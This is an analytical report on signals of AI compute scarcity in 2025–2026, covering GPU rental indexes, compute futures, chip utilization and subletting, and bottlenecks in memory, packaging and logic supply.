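Rents fell for two years as providers built up large stocks of chips and competed to keep them rented. Demand for older H100s then held up and later rose, although most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling because Blackwell chips did the same work at a much lower cost. SemiAnalysis attributes the change to open-weight models, image and video generation, and above all AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which work through long tasks and use many tokens.

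Supply also fell short of plans. Memory prices rose so steeply in January 2026 that server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some neoclouds then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return was too low. By March renters could hardly find an H100 or B200 for any length of contract, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

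The one-year contract rate rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 at the middle of the range. Over the same period the composite moved from $2.84 to $2.80, showing no sign of the worst shortage since 2023. Its sources probably include many posted prices, which providers left unchanged even after they ran out of capacity.

Other measures did show the change. Spheron reports that Silicon Data's H100 price rose from $2.00 to $2.20 between December 9 and January 6, while its A100 and B200 prices stayed flat. Later in 2026, Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand neocloud prices for all three chips had risen by 15 to 20 percent since January. The B200's price then rose fastest. On Ornn's index, it cost $0.28 more than the previous generation's H200 in early March and $1.80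 more by late April. These figures imply that the H200 rose 55 percent, from about $2.03 to $3.15, while the B200 rose 114 percent.

Tunguz noticed that every major model release since September 2025 came shortly before or during a jump in B200 rental prices. This could mean that new models create demand for chips, but developers released major models so often during this period that many price rises would have occurred near a release by chance.

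By autumn, the direction of rental prices was less clear. The index of completed H100 rentals in EconoTimes' comparison fell 1.8 percent in the week to October 16 but was still 4.6 percent higher than a month before. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus that had built up over a few weeks. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that some start-ups were trying to sublet servers. Rents could fall for several weeks and still end the year well above where they started.

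### Term rates and forward curves

Long contracts contain some information about future rents. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, distinguishes three rates. The spot rate is today's rent. The term rate is the hourly price of reserving a chip for a fixed period that starts now. The forward rate is the rent that today's term rates imply for a later period.

Suppose a one-year contract costs $4.00 an hour and a two-year contract costs $3.60. Over two years the longer contract costs 24 months at $3.60, and the shorter one covers the first 12 months at $4.00. The rate for the second year, ignoring interest, is therefore:

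(24 × $3.60 − 12 × $4.00) / 12 = $3.20

Repeating the calculation for other pairs of contracts produces a forward curve. Silicon Data introduced one for the A100, H100 and B200 in April 2026.

In a market where traders can easily buy and resell, competition keeps the forward rate in line with term rates. If someone offered chips for the second year at $2.50, a trader could sell a two-year contract, cover it with a one-year contract plus the cheap second year, and keep the difference. Traders can do this only if contracts are interchangeable and they can get the chips they promised. Unused chip-hours also expire, so nobody can store cheap ones for later. Forward rates for chips are therefore tied less closely to term rates than forward rates for government bonds are.

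Even a well-made forward curve reflects more than expected rents. Because lenders prefer longer commitments, neoclouds often accept lower rent to get them, so the forward rate can be lower than the rent people expect. In a shortage, buyers may instead pay extra for certainty. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some long contracts on Silicon Data's first curve cost more than on-demand rentals because companies feared they would not get chips later.

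The H100 record is too short to establish whether a large discount on long contracts predicts lower rents, because rents fell after one such discount and rose after another. In the second half of 2023, one-year contracts cost less than half as much as the composite, and a year later the composite had fallen by about 40 percent. In October 2025, one-year contracts were about 40 percent cheaper than the composite, but rents then rose. A provider that signed a one-year contract at the October midpoint earned 28 percent less per hour than one that waited until March. The providers and renters with the most money at stake thus failed to see the 2026 shortage five months ahead.

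Rents still differed widely by contract term in late 2026. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared yearly revenue per megawatt, using figures that data center owners disclosed or analysts estimated. The last column converts those figures to hourly rents per chip, assuming 480 chips per megawatt, the density SemiAnalysis gives for the GB300.

| Length of commitment | Revenue per MW per year | Approximate rent per GPU-hour |
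|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years (IREN) | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| 5 years (several deals) | $9.7 million to $18.7 million | $2.30 to $4.45 |

The hourly figures are only approximate because the deals involve different hardware and services, but a developer that needed chips immediately paid about two to four times as much as one that had committed for five years. High short-term rents raise the cost of enlarging a frontier training run at short notice, but not necessarily the cost of running it on capacity the developer reserved long before.

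### Futures and the problem of private deals

Futures contracts would let buyers and sellers trade on future GPU rents directly. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set out plans for H100 and B200 futures on its New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), starting on October 5, 2026, if regulators did not object. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, the number of hours in an average month, and the exchange would list contracts for 36 consecutive months. At the end of a contract's month, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's index in cash.

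For example, a developer that expects to rent 1,000 B200s next June could buy 1,000 June contracts at $5 per GPU-hour. If the index finishes at $6, the developer receives $1 for each of 730,000 GPU-hours, or $730,000, which offsets the higher rent. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) reports trader Don Wilson's argument that this protection would make it cheaper to raise capital for computing. Active trading would also produce a new signal, a public price for computing up to three years ahead.

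Several rivals have similar plans. Ornn is working with Intercontinental Exchange. Nodal Exchange and Compute Desk announced futures in September 2026, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). *The Basis of Intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Cahill, notes that traders outside the United States can already buy contracts with no end date and that finance has moved faster than standardization.

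*AI Token Futures Market* argues that futures on physical chips are unlikely to work. Nvidia introduces a new generation every 18 to 24 months, so the chip in a 12-month contract could be out of date by delivery. Chips also differ in too many ways to be interchangeable, and Nvidia's market share of over 80 percent gives it great influence over prices. A cash-settled contract on rental prices avoids the delivery problem, and the H100's recovery in 2026 shows that an old chip can stay in demand. The objections about interchangeability and Nvidia's influence still apply.

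US regulators are more concerned about the price data. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Its preliminary view was that prices form mainly in "opaque bilateral transactions", private deals between one buyer and one seller, which it said carry most of the market's economic value. The CFTC asked whether an exchange should be able to settle contracts on data that the regulator itself may be unable to observe or check. The 60-day comment period ended about two weeks after CME had planned to start trading.

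The CFTC also asked how a large provider might manipulate an index. A provider that held futures could raise its posted price, send its chips to a market the index doesn't cover, or hold back deals on the days that count toward settlement. Each would change the index without changing the supply of computing, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Indexes based on completed deals are harder to influence than those based on posted prices, but they remain vulnerable in a small market with few sellers.

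### Comparing rent with the cost of a chip

Comparing rent with the cost of supplying a chip shows how much of the rent reflects scarcity. The main cost is capital. An annuity factor converts the purchase price into equal yearly payments that cover both repayment and interest:

cost per hour = P × a / (8,760 × u), where a = r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

P is the installed price of the chip, r the yearly interest rate, n the chip's working life in years, and u the share of the year's 8,760 hours for which someone rents it. At 7 percent interest, a chip with an installed price of $60,000 and a five-year life has an annuity factor of 0.244, so its owner pays about $14,630 a year. If the chip is rented for 85 percent of the year, or 7,446 hours, the cost is $1.97 per rented hour. At 15 percent interest, it is $2.40.

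| Assumptions | At 7% interest | At 15% interest |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000, 5 years, 85% of hours | $1.97 | $2.40 |
| Installed price of $75,000 | $2.46 | $3.00 |
| Only 60% of hours rented | $2.78 | $3.41 |
| 3-year life | $3.07 | $3.53 |

The $60,000 price may be low. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) used a quote of $600,000 for a system with eight B200s, or $75,000 each, including networking. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives a median asking price of $68,035 per chip for new B300 servers. Neither figure includes the building. Electricity would add about $0.17 an hour per chip, based on Epoch AI's cost model and the number of chips per gigawatt at Colossus 2. An owner also has to pay for staff and maintenance.

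In early March 2026, Ornn's index put the B200's rental price at $2.31, close to these estimates. About seven weeks later it was $4.95. With the other assumptions in the first row of the table unchanged, the interest rate would have to be about 54 percent to produce that rent. Chip prices and borrowing costs cannot have risen nearly enough in that time, so most of the increase was due to scarcity.

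An owner's rent rises above cost when competitors can't quickly add more chips, but the rise doesn't show whether Nvidia has none to deliver, no building has power for them, or no bank will finance them. Lenders can also restrict supply by refusing to lend, without charging a high interest rate, and the cost formula would miss that. In a note in its request for comments, the CFTC quotes the economist Federico Bandi on a related problem: rent reflects both the cost of building and running data centers and the value of the work they do. A rise may therefore come from either supply or demand.

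Other prices can help distinguish the causes. The table shows how each shortage would probably affect prices if it occurred alone and demand stayed strong.

| What is short | Rent of running chips | Purchase price of chips | Rent of powered data center space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | rises | rises | flat or falls |
| Powered sites | rises | flat or falls | rises |
| Credit | rises | flat or falls | flat or falls |

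In 2023 the H100's purchase price rose along with its rent, which suggests that chips were the main limit. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis reported higher prices for memory, data center space, fiber optic cable and gas turbines at the same time, which is consistent with rising demand across the whole industry and with several inputs being close to their limits, rather than just one. In the surplus of November 2026, servers went unsold while rents fell, which fits weaker demand or a burst of new supply better than a shortage of powered sites. Such a shortage could also leave servers unsold, but it should have pushed rents up.

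### Rising rents and falling token prices

AI companies charge many of their customers by the token. Token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, November 30, 2026). Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Phillips interprets the divergence as a squeeze on profits. AI companies pay more for computing and receive less for what they make with it, so sustained profits look unlikely soon. If investors respond by withdrawing funding, capital could become the limit on AI training even while GPU rental prices remain high.

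Optimists reply that cheaper tokens could increase the demand for chips. They cite the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century British economist who argued that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Phillips accepts that usage has surged but points out that spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were also slowing their spending most. Ramp's data cover spending by its business customers, but not spending by consumers or the computing that AI labs use for their own research and training.

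A third possibility is that better hardware and software have made each chip more productive. An AI company's hourly revenue from a chip is the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour multiplied by the price per token. If output rises from 10 million to 30 million tokens an hour while the price falls from $1 to $0.50 per million, revenue rises from $10 to $15 an hour, and the company can afford a higher rent. Whether this happened in 2026 depends on how fast output per chip grew, which rental and token prices don't measure.

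A token price index can fall when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* is a blended price across frontier and open-weight models. The Innermost Loop's *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index* describes Ornn's version, which divides the total dollars that customers paid a lab by the total tokens they bought. Suppose a lab sells one model at $10 per million tokens and another at $1. If customers move from an even split to buying 80 percent of their tokens from the cheaper model, the average falls from $5.50 to $2.80.

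The profit squeeze is a plausible warning sign about capital, but the two prices alone don't establish it. An analyst would also need to know the revenue per chip-hour and the share of chip demand that comes from training, which earns nothing until the developer has a model to sell.

### How early rents move

The winter of 2025–26 is the best-documented test of how early rental prices signal a shortage. Silicon Data's H100 figure began to rise in December, one-year contracts passed $2 in late January, and on-demand H100s sold out in February. The December rise gave a month or two of warning, but at first only the H100's price had moved, and many analysts would have waited for confirmation. Ornn's B200 index, which tracks the price of completed deals, lagged the shortage. It was still at $2.31 in early March, when SemiAnalysis was already describing B200s as nearly impossible to find, and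 it more than doubled only afterward.

GPU rents are published with a short delay, from an hour for the composite to about a month for the contract survey, but they give little advance warning of scarce computing. By Moore and Shiskin's definitions, they look closer to a coincident indicator of that scarcity than a leading one. A month's notice helps a renter but is too short for a utility that needs years to add power supply. Rents probably do lead investment, since high rents encourage neoclouds to order more chips, but tight supply or a lender's refusal can prevent those orders from becoming clusters.

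The one-year contract rate deserves the most weight because it covers more of the market than the other measures and moved clearly in 2026. Prices from completed on-demand rentals are a useful second source. Posted prices are most misleading in a severe shortage, when providers may have no GPUs left at the advertised price. None of these measures covers the large private contracts behind most frontier training.

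## Chip utilization, idle chips and subletting

Rental prices don't show how many chips are idle, or why. Utilization figures should, but companies use "utilization" for at least four different measures. A cloud company can truthfully report 95 percent utilization while its chips do less than a quarter of the arithmetic they could.

### Four measures with one name

The share of chips powered on is the fraction of all the chips a company owns, including those in storage, that are running in data centers. The share rented is the fraction of powered chips that a customer is paying for. The share busy is the fraction of time that chips spend running programs. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the amount of arithmetic a training run needs divided by the most its chips could theoretically perform in the same time.

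The following example is illustrative. A company owns 100,000 chips and rents them to developers who use them only for training.

| Measure | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Powered on | 80,000 of 100,000 owned | 80% |
| Rented | 76,000 of 80,000 powered on | 95% |
| Busy | 57,000 of 76,000 rented, on average | 75% |
| MFU while busy | 22,800 chips' worth of arithmetic from 57,000 | 40% |

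The company's sales staff would probably quote 95 percent, and its customers' engineers 40 percent. Multiplying all four figures gives 23 percent, which is the share of the entire chip stock's theoretical output that goes into training.

The busy share can overstate how much arithmetic chips are doing, because Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts a chip as busy whenever at least one program is running on it. The tool usually also counts chips as busy while they exchange data with each other during a large training run.

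MFU is stricter. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, so:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens) / (chips × peak speed × training time)

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each of its 16,000 H100s could perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Together they could have performed 9.8 × 10²⁵ over the 72 days of training. The model FLOP utilization (MFU) for the whole run, including interruptions, was therefore about 39 percent. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for different stages.

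An MFU of 40 percent shows how much a developer could gain from better software, not that 60 percent of its chips are spare. Raising MFU from 40 to 50 percent would give a run a quarter more computation from the same chips, which partly substitutes for buying more.

### Where chips stand idle

The location of idle capacity says more about the binding constraint than the amount.

| Observation | Likely limit | Another possible reason |
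|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage, no powered site | power or finished buildings | normal installation time |
| Powered halls without chips | chip supply | no money to buy chips |
| Rented chips offered for sublet | weak demand or overcommitment | newer chips have replaced them |

The best-known case of chips in storage is Microsoft's. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast around the start of November 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. He said chip supply was not the problem: "I don't have warm shells to plug into," meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. This is unusually direct evidence, because Nadella was in a position to know and was admitting that expensive equipment was earning nothing. But he didn't say how many chips there were, and warm shells can be scarce because of slow construction as well as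 a lack of electricity.

Some chips are always waiting for installation, even when there is plenty of power. A company that receives 30,000 chips a month and takes two months to install each batch will have about 60,000 idle at any time, or about 30,000 if installation takes one month. In 2026, hyperscalers brought Nvidia's Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). A fall in stored chips could therefore reflect faster installation rather than more power.

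Nvidia's delivery policy can also hide a power shortage. Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said on its November 17, 2026 earnings call that before scheduling a shipment, Nvidia checks whether the customer has funding and whether the data center can receive the equipment and connect it to power in the quarter it arrives, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). If Nvidia applies these checks strictly, a customer without power will have a postponed order instead of idle chips. A low number of idle chips would then be weak evidence that power is plentiful.

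Evidence that racks are empty for lack of chips is strongest in China, where US export controls restrict purchases. Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), a collection of company profiles, identifies chips as the limit for Alibaba and Baidu in autumn 2026, electricity for Google and Meta, and the work of turning on power and cooling for SpaceX. These are one publication's judgements, and it doesn't count empty racks, but they show why an industry-wide utilization figure could hide a shortage of chips at some companies and of power at others.

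### Sold-out statements

Cloud companies and chip makers often say that all their capacity is sold. On its November 19, 2025 earnings call, Nvidia said that the clouds were sold out and the installed base of its GPUs was fully utilized, according to a summary by VectorShift. Less than three weeks earlier, Nadella had said that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in. The two statements are compatible because a chip in storage is not part of the installed base. Nvidia also named power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints, so the call is of little use for ranking them.

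Amazon's cloud business said in autumn 2026 that it was sold out into 2028 (Second Order, October 27). Much of the capacity for 2028 does not exist yet, so the statement is evidence about orders but offers little evidence about how heavily today's chips are used.

A customer may also pay for capacity it doesn't need. Anthropic's November 10 prospectus lists $278.5 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Second Order says Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the computers. If Anthropic's demand fell, those clouds could still count the capacity as sold, so the share rented would stay high and only the share in use would fall.

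Lease renewals are better evidence, since a customer who renews already knows how much it uses the chips. Kress said on the November 2026 call that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original price. B300 rents had risen more than 60 percent since the chip's launch. Kress attributed this demand to lower token prices, which had fallen almost 60 percent since May. As evidence of rising use, Kress said that weekly token volume on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many AI models, was 35 times that of a year earlier.

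"Up to twice" describes the most expensive renewal, not the average one. Customers who signed when rents were near their low in late 2025 would face a steep increase even if the market had since begun to cool. Kress's comparison for the B300 starts at its launch, so it could not show a fall over the preceding month.

### Returned and sublet chips

A week after Nvidia's call, SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a broader cooling in rents. A few weeks earlier, it had found rents still rising. Its first example of the cooling was SpaceX's 20 to 35 percent rent cut for small clusters of Blackwell chips. Small customers had been paying a premium because chips were hard to find. The new price of $10–12 per GPU-hour roughly matched what Anthropic and Google paid for large volumes, so the premium had mostly disappeared, according to SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

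The same briefing reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering the chips to new tenants from early 2027, though some headlines described them as already returned. Its asking price was about $5 per GPU-hour, 23 percent below the price of completed H200 rentals at the time.

Fifty thousand chips is about three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but a small part of what Anthropic rents. At $5 an hour per chip, the cluster would bring in about $180 million a month. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX were due to reach $3.1 billion a month in December, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). That is more than twice the rate in the deal Anthropic signed earlier in 2026, so its total bill from SpaceX was growing even as it gave up an older cluster.

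Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the SpaceX agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very likely keep renting and wanted much more capacity. Musk had a financial incentive to say so, because Anthropic accounted for nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

Smaller developers also had spare chips, and brokers told The Information that the start-ups trying to sublet servers were doing so quietly. A start-up that pays $9 an hour for a chip and sublets it at $6 loses $3 an hour, rather than the $9 it would lose by leaving the chip idle. Its offer shows that it values the chip at less than the market rent, but not whether it lost customers, ran out of money or ordered too much during the shortage.

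### Competing explanations

The least alarming explanation is that newer chips are replacing older ones. Nvidia announced in November that Vera Rubin had shipped, and the platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries. A developer expecting Rubin chips has less use for H200s. But replacement alone would probably have lowered rental prices most for the oldest chips. Parekh reports that prices on Ornn's index of completed rentals have fallen from their recent peaks by 24 percent for the B300, 16 percent for the H200 and 9 percent for the B200, so the newest of the three fell most. That could still fit if Rubin competes most directly with the B300, but it is hard to explain by old hardware simply going out of date.

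New supply may explain more. The US government introduced rules in November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centers in Southeast Asia, and SemiAnalysis expects the rules to free capacity for American customers. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Owners who expect this supply have an incentive to sign tenants before rents fall. SpaceX's incentive is particularly strong because most of its leases are short and it plans to add about 10 GW of computing capacity in 2027.

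Anthropic's contract terms may matter too. From early 2027, it can leave the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice, while its minimum payments to the three large clouds are fixed. A developer in that position would give up the SpaceX chips first, even if its total need for computing were still rising.

Musk, however, said that rents were falling for deployments of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising for large, tightly connected training clusters, and that SpaceX's average rent was going up, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). If he is right, the cuts are weak evidence about frontier training, because a frontier run can't use thousands of small clusters scattered among different sites. The distinction is technically plausible. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic after it ran into delays and mismatched chips while connecting the site to its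 other data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting that Constantin relayed in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). But Musk is the seller, and neither he nor SpaceX published the contract prices that would settle the question.

Weaker demand is also possible, and it could occur alongside all of these other explanations. The start-ups' sublets are the cases most consistent with it. Replacement or contract terms would explain the H200 cluster at least as well, since Anthropic was adding capacity elsewhere. None of the late-2026 reports shows a leading developer with a large, modern cluster that it couldn't use.

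### Usage caps and waiting lists

Anyone can see when an AI company limits customers' use of a model. OpenAI restricted image generation in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's GPUs were "melting". In November 2026, 东方财富网 linked usage limits at the Chinese developer DeepSeek to tight computing supply. Such limits appear immediately, and researchers could easily record them every day.

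A tighter usage cap may accompany a larger training run if the developer has moved chips from serving customers to training. Developers may also cap usage for commercial reasons. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025 partly because some subscribers ran its coding tool around the clock or shared accounts. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has reason to restrict its heaviest users even when it has idle chips.

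Waiting lists for rented chips are closer to the market that developers use, but they overstate demand when joining is free. A customer that needs 1,000 chips and joins five lists adds 5,000 to the apparent shortage, and may leave all five lists when one provider delivers. Repeated attempts to rent a chip on demand would give a more reliable record, but it would cover small rentals and not the large clusters that frontier developers reserve.

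### Reliability

The most useful data are private. Owners know how many chips they have in storage, tenants know how many are busy, and Nvidia asks customers about their sites and funding before it ships. Outsiders mostly hear what these companies choose to tell them. Saying it is sold out helps a cloud company keep its rents up and reassure shareholders about its spending. A start-up with too many servers has good reason to keep quiet, since news of the surplus could worry investors and weaken its bargaining position.

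Suppose cloud companies had a 95 percent chance of saying they were sold out during a real shortage and an 80 percent chance of saying so otherwise. The noise-to-signal ratio would be 0.84, so the statement would hardly change an analyst's view. A company's silence after years of such statements might be more informative. Actions that cost money also deserve more weight than statements. SpaceX gave up revenue when it cut its rents, and some customers paid higher prices to renew their Hopper leases.

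Even good evidence of this kind tends to appear late. Ornn's B300 index peaked in mid-October 2026, about six weeks before the reports of SpaceX's cuts and longer before the reports that start-ups were subletting servers. A formal notice to end a lease would come earlier (under the SpaceX agreement, 90 days before the chips change hands), but landlords and tenants rarely publish such notices.

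## Memory, packaging and other chip supply signals

Signals from factories concern chips that will reach data centers months or years later, so they should give more warning of a shortage than utilization, which covers only chips that already exist. But they are harder to interpret, because an AI processor needs several components and a shortage of any one can hold up the rest.

In an AI chip, a logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it store data and deliver it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the HBM, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the silicon wafers that it cuts into logic dies. It then joins the dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS. Chipmakers print the finest patterns on logic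 and memory wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

These steps expand at very different speeds. The factory building times and machine numbers in the table come from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis.

| Step | Time to expand | Main public signal | Frequency |
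|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 2 to 3 years for a new factory | TSMC's revenue | monthly |
| Memory | about 2 years for a new factory | contract prices, makers' results | quarterly |
| Packaging | about a year (capacity nearly doubled in 2025) | TSMC's spending plans | quarterly |
| Lithography machines | many years (from about 70 machines a year in 2026 to just over 100 by 2030) | ASML's orders and output plans | quarterly |

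TSMC's monthly revenue is the most frequently published of these figures. In July 2026 it was up 44.7 percent, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review of company disclosures by the data vendor SEC-API.io. But the total includes chips for phones and PCs, and it doesn't separate higher prices from more wafers.

Capacity can also run out long before the shortage appears in revenue. By Patel's account, Google asked TSMC for more wafers several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. When Google later wanted more, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. Patel inferred this from supply chain data and presents it as likely rather than established.

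### Shares of packaging, memory and logic

In March 2026, Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers. Somala concluded that packaging and HBM had been the main bottlenecks.

Somala estimated each company's chip output, calculated how many components those chips needed, and divided those amounts by world supply. Factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before, so the supply figures are from those earlier periods.

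Somala calculated packaging use as a percentage of capacity, so a figure near 100 percent means the production lines were almost full. For HBM, Somala calculated the percentage of sales, using Micron's estimates of market size. Since nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, the four companies' share of sales would be high even if memory makers had idle factories. A high share therefore doesn't show that HBM was scarce, but Epoch AI reports that all three makers had effectively sold out and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

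AI chips used only a small share of logic wafers, so their designers could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers, whereas there were almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging or HBM. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious limit as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

The bottleneck moved from packaging to HBM during 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly data. At the start of the year, the four designers were using nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. Their share fell to 80–85 percent after TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM jumped, and by the second half of the year they were using nearly all of it. Part of that jump came from US export controls, which shut out Chinese buyers, so the jump overstates how much scarcer HBM became.

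Packaging went from scarce to more available and back to scarce in about 18 months, less time than it takes to build a chip factory. TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected 100,000 by the end of 2026. Yet in July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that tight packaging capacity was "limiting my customers' growth". SEC-API.io's review forecasts that the shortfall will narrow from about 20 percent to 10 percent by the end of 2026 and disappear during 2027.

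### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new factories. Patel says it was clear by 2024 that AI models working with longer texts would need more memory, but prices took about a year to respond and makers took another three to six months to start building. New factories will therefore add little before late 2027 or 2028. Making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM, the working memory in PCs, phones and servers, because a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

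DRAM contract prices, which makers negotiate with large customers, rose 93 to 98 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and another 58 to 63 percent in the second, tripling in six months, according to SEC-API.io's review. In the quarter that Micron reported in June, its prices rose about 60 percent while its volume grew by only a few percent. This is strong evidence of a supply limit, since makers with spare capacity would have shipped much more at such prices.

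The increases then slowed. The research firm TrendForce forecast a rise of 10 to 15 percent for the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). For 2027, it forecast rises of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter and zero to 5 percent in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

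Slower growth in memory prices doesn't necessarily mean that the shortage is easing, because when makers ration memory, its price understates its shadow price (the value to buyers of one more unit). *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that makers were restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to fall by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. This forecast probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements, since TrendForce expects total output to grow and *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) had found that makers were still signing such agreements.

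Memory makers and analysts disagree about how long the memory shortage will last. SK Hynix's chief executive said that 2027 would bring the worst shortage in the industry's history and that demand would exceed capacity beyond 2030. TrendForce's central forecast is that DRAM contract prices will fall broadly from the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). Morales (2026) points out in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* that this is years sooner than the makers suggest. Makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices.

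Expensive memory can also turn a chip shortage into a capital shortage. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would rise 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027, and memory's share of that spending would grow from 47 to 68 percent. The table shows the implied spending, with the 2025 total set at 100.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
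| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Total spending would rise by half, but spending on everything except memory would fall by 9 percent. These shares are uncertain. In March, Patel estimated a share of only about 30 percent for 2026, and in November TrendForce lowered its forecast of 2027 memory sales. Even so, if memory takes a growing share of spending, a larger budget may not mean more computing.

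### Epoch AI's count of computing power sold

Component figures show what might limit chip supply, but the most direct public measure of supply itself is an October 2026 estimate by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI. They estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023.

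Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's quarterly AI hardware revenue among chip models, then dividing each model's share by its estimated price. To add different models together, it converts them into H100 equivalents based on how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

This method can overcount chips when prices rise. Nvidia has told customers to expect price increases of more than 15 percent on its main systems from the start of 2027. An analyst who missed a 15 percent rise would overestimate the number of chips by 15 percent.

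Juniewicz and You saw some sign of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Other products were growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the Google TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, although the number of chips rose only about 65 percent.

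The 2.5-fold figure is also not comparable with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, which describes the total computing power available rather than the amount sold each quarter.

A shortage of HBM, powered buildings or credit would reduce sales, and so would weaker demand, so even a real slowdown would not show which input is the limit. Nvidia's inventory could help distinguish these causes, because the company reports raw materials, work in progress and finished goods separately. Logic dies waiting for memory would add to work in progress, while chips that customers couldn't take would add to finished goods. A company can also build up finished goods before a product launch, so a rise in one quarter is weak evidence that customers can't take more chips.

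### Patel's case that lithography will bind by 2030

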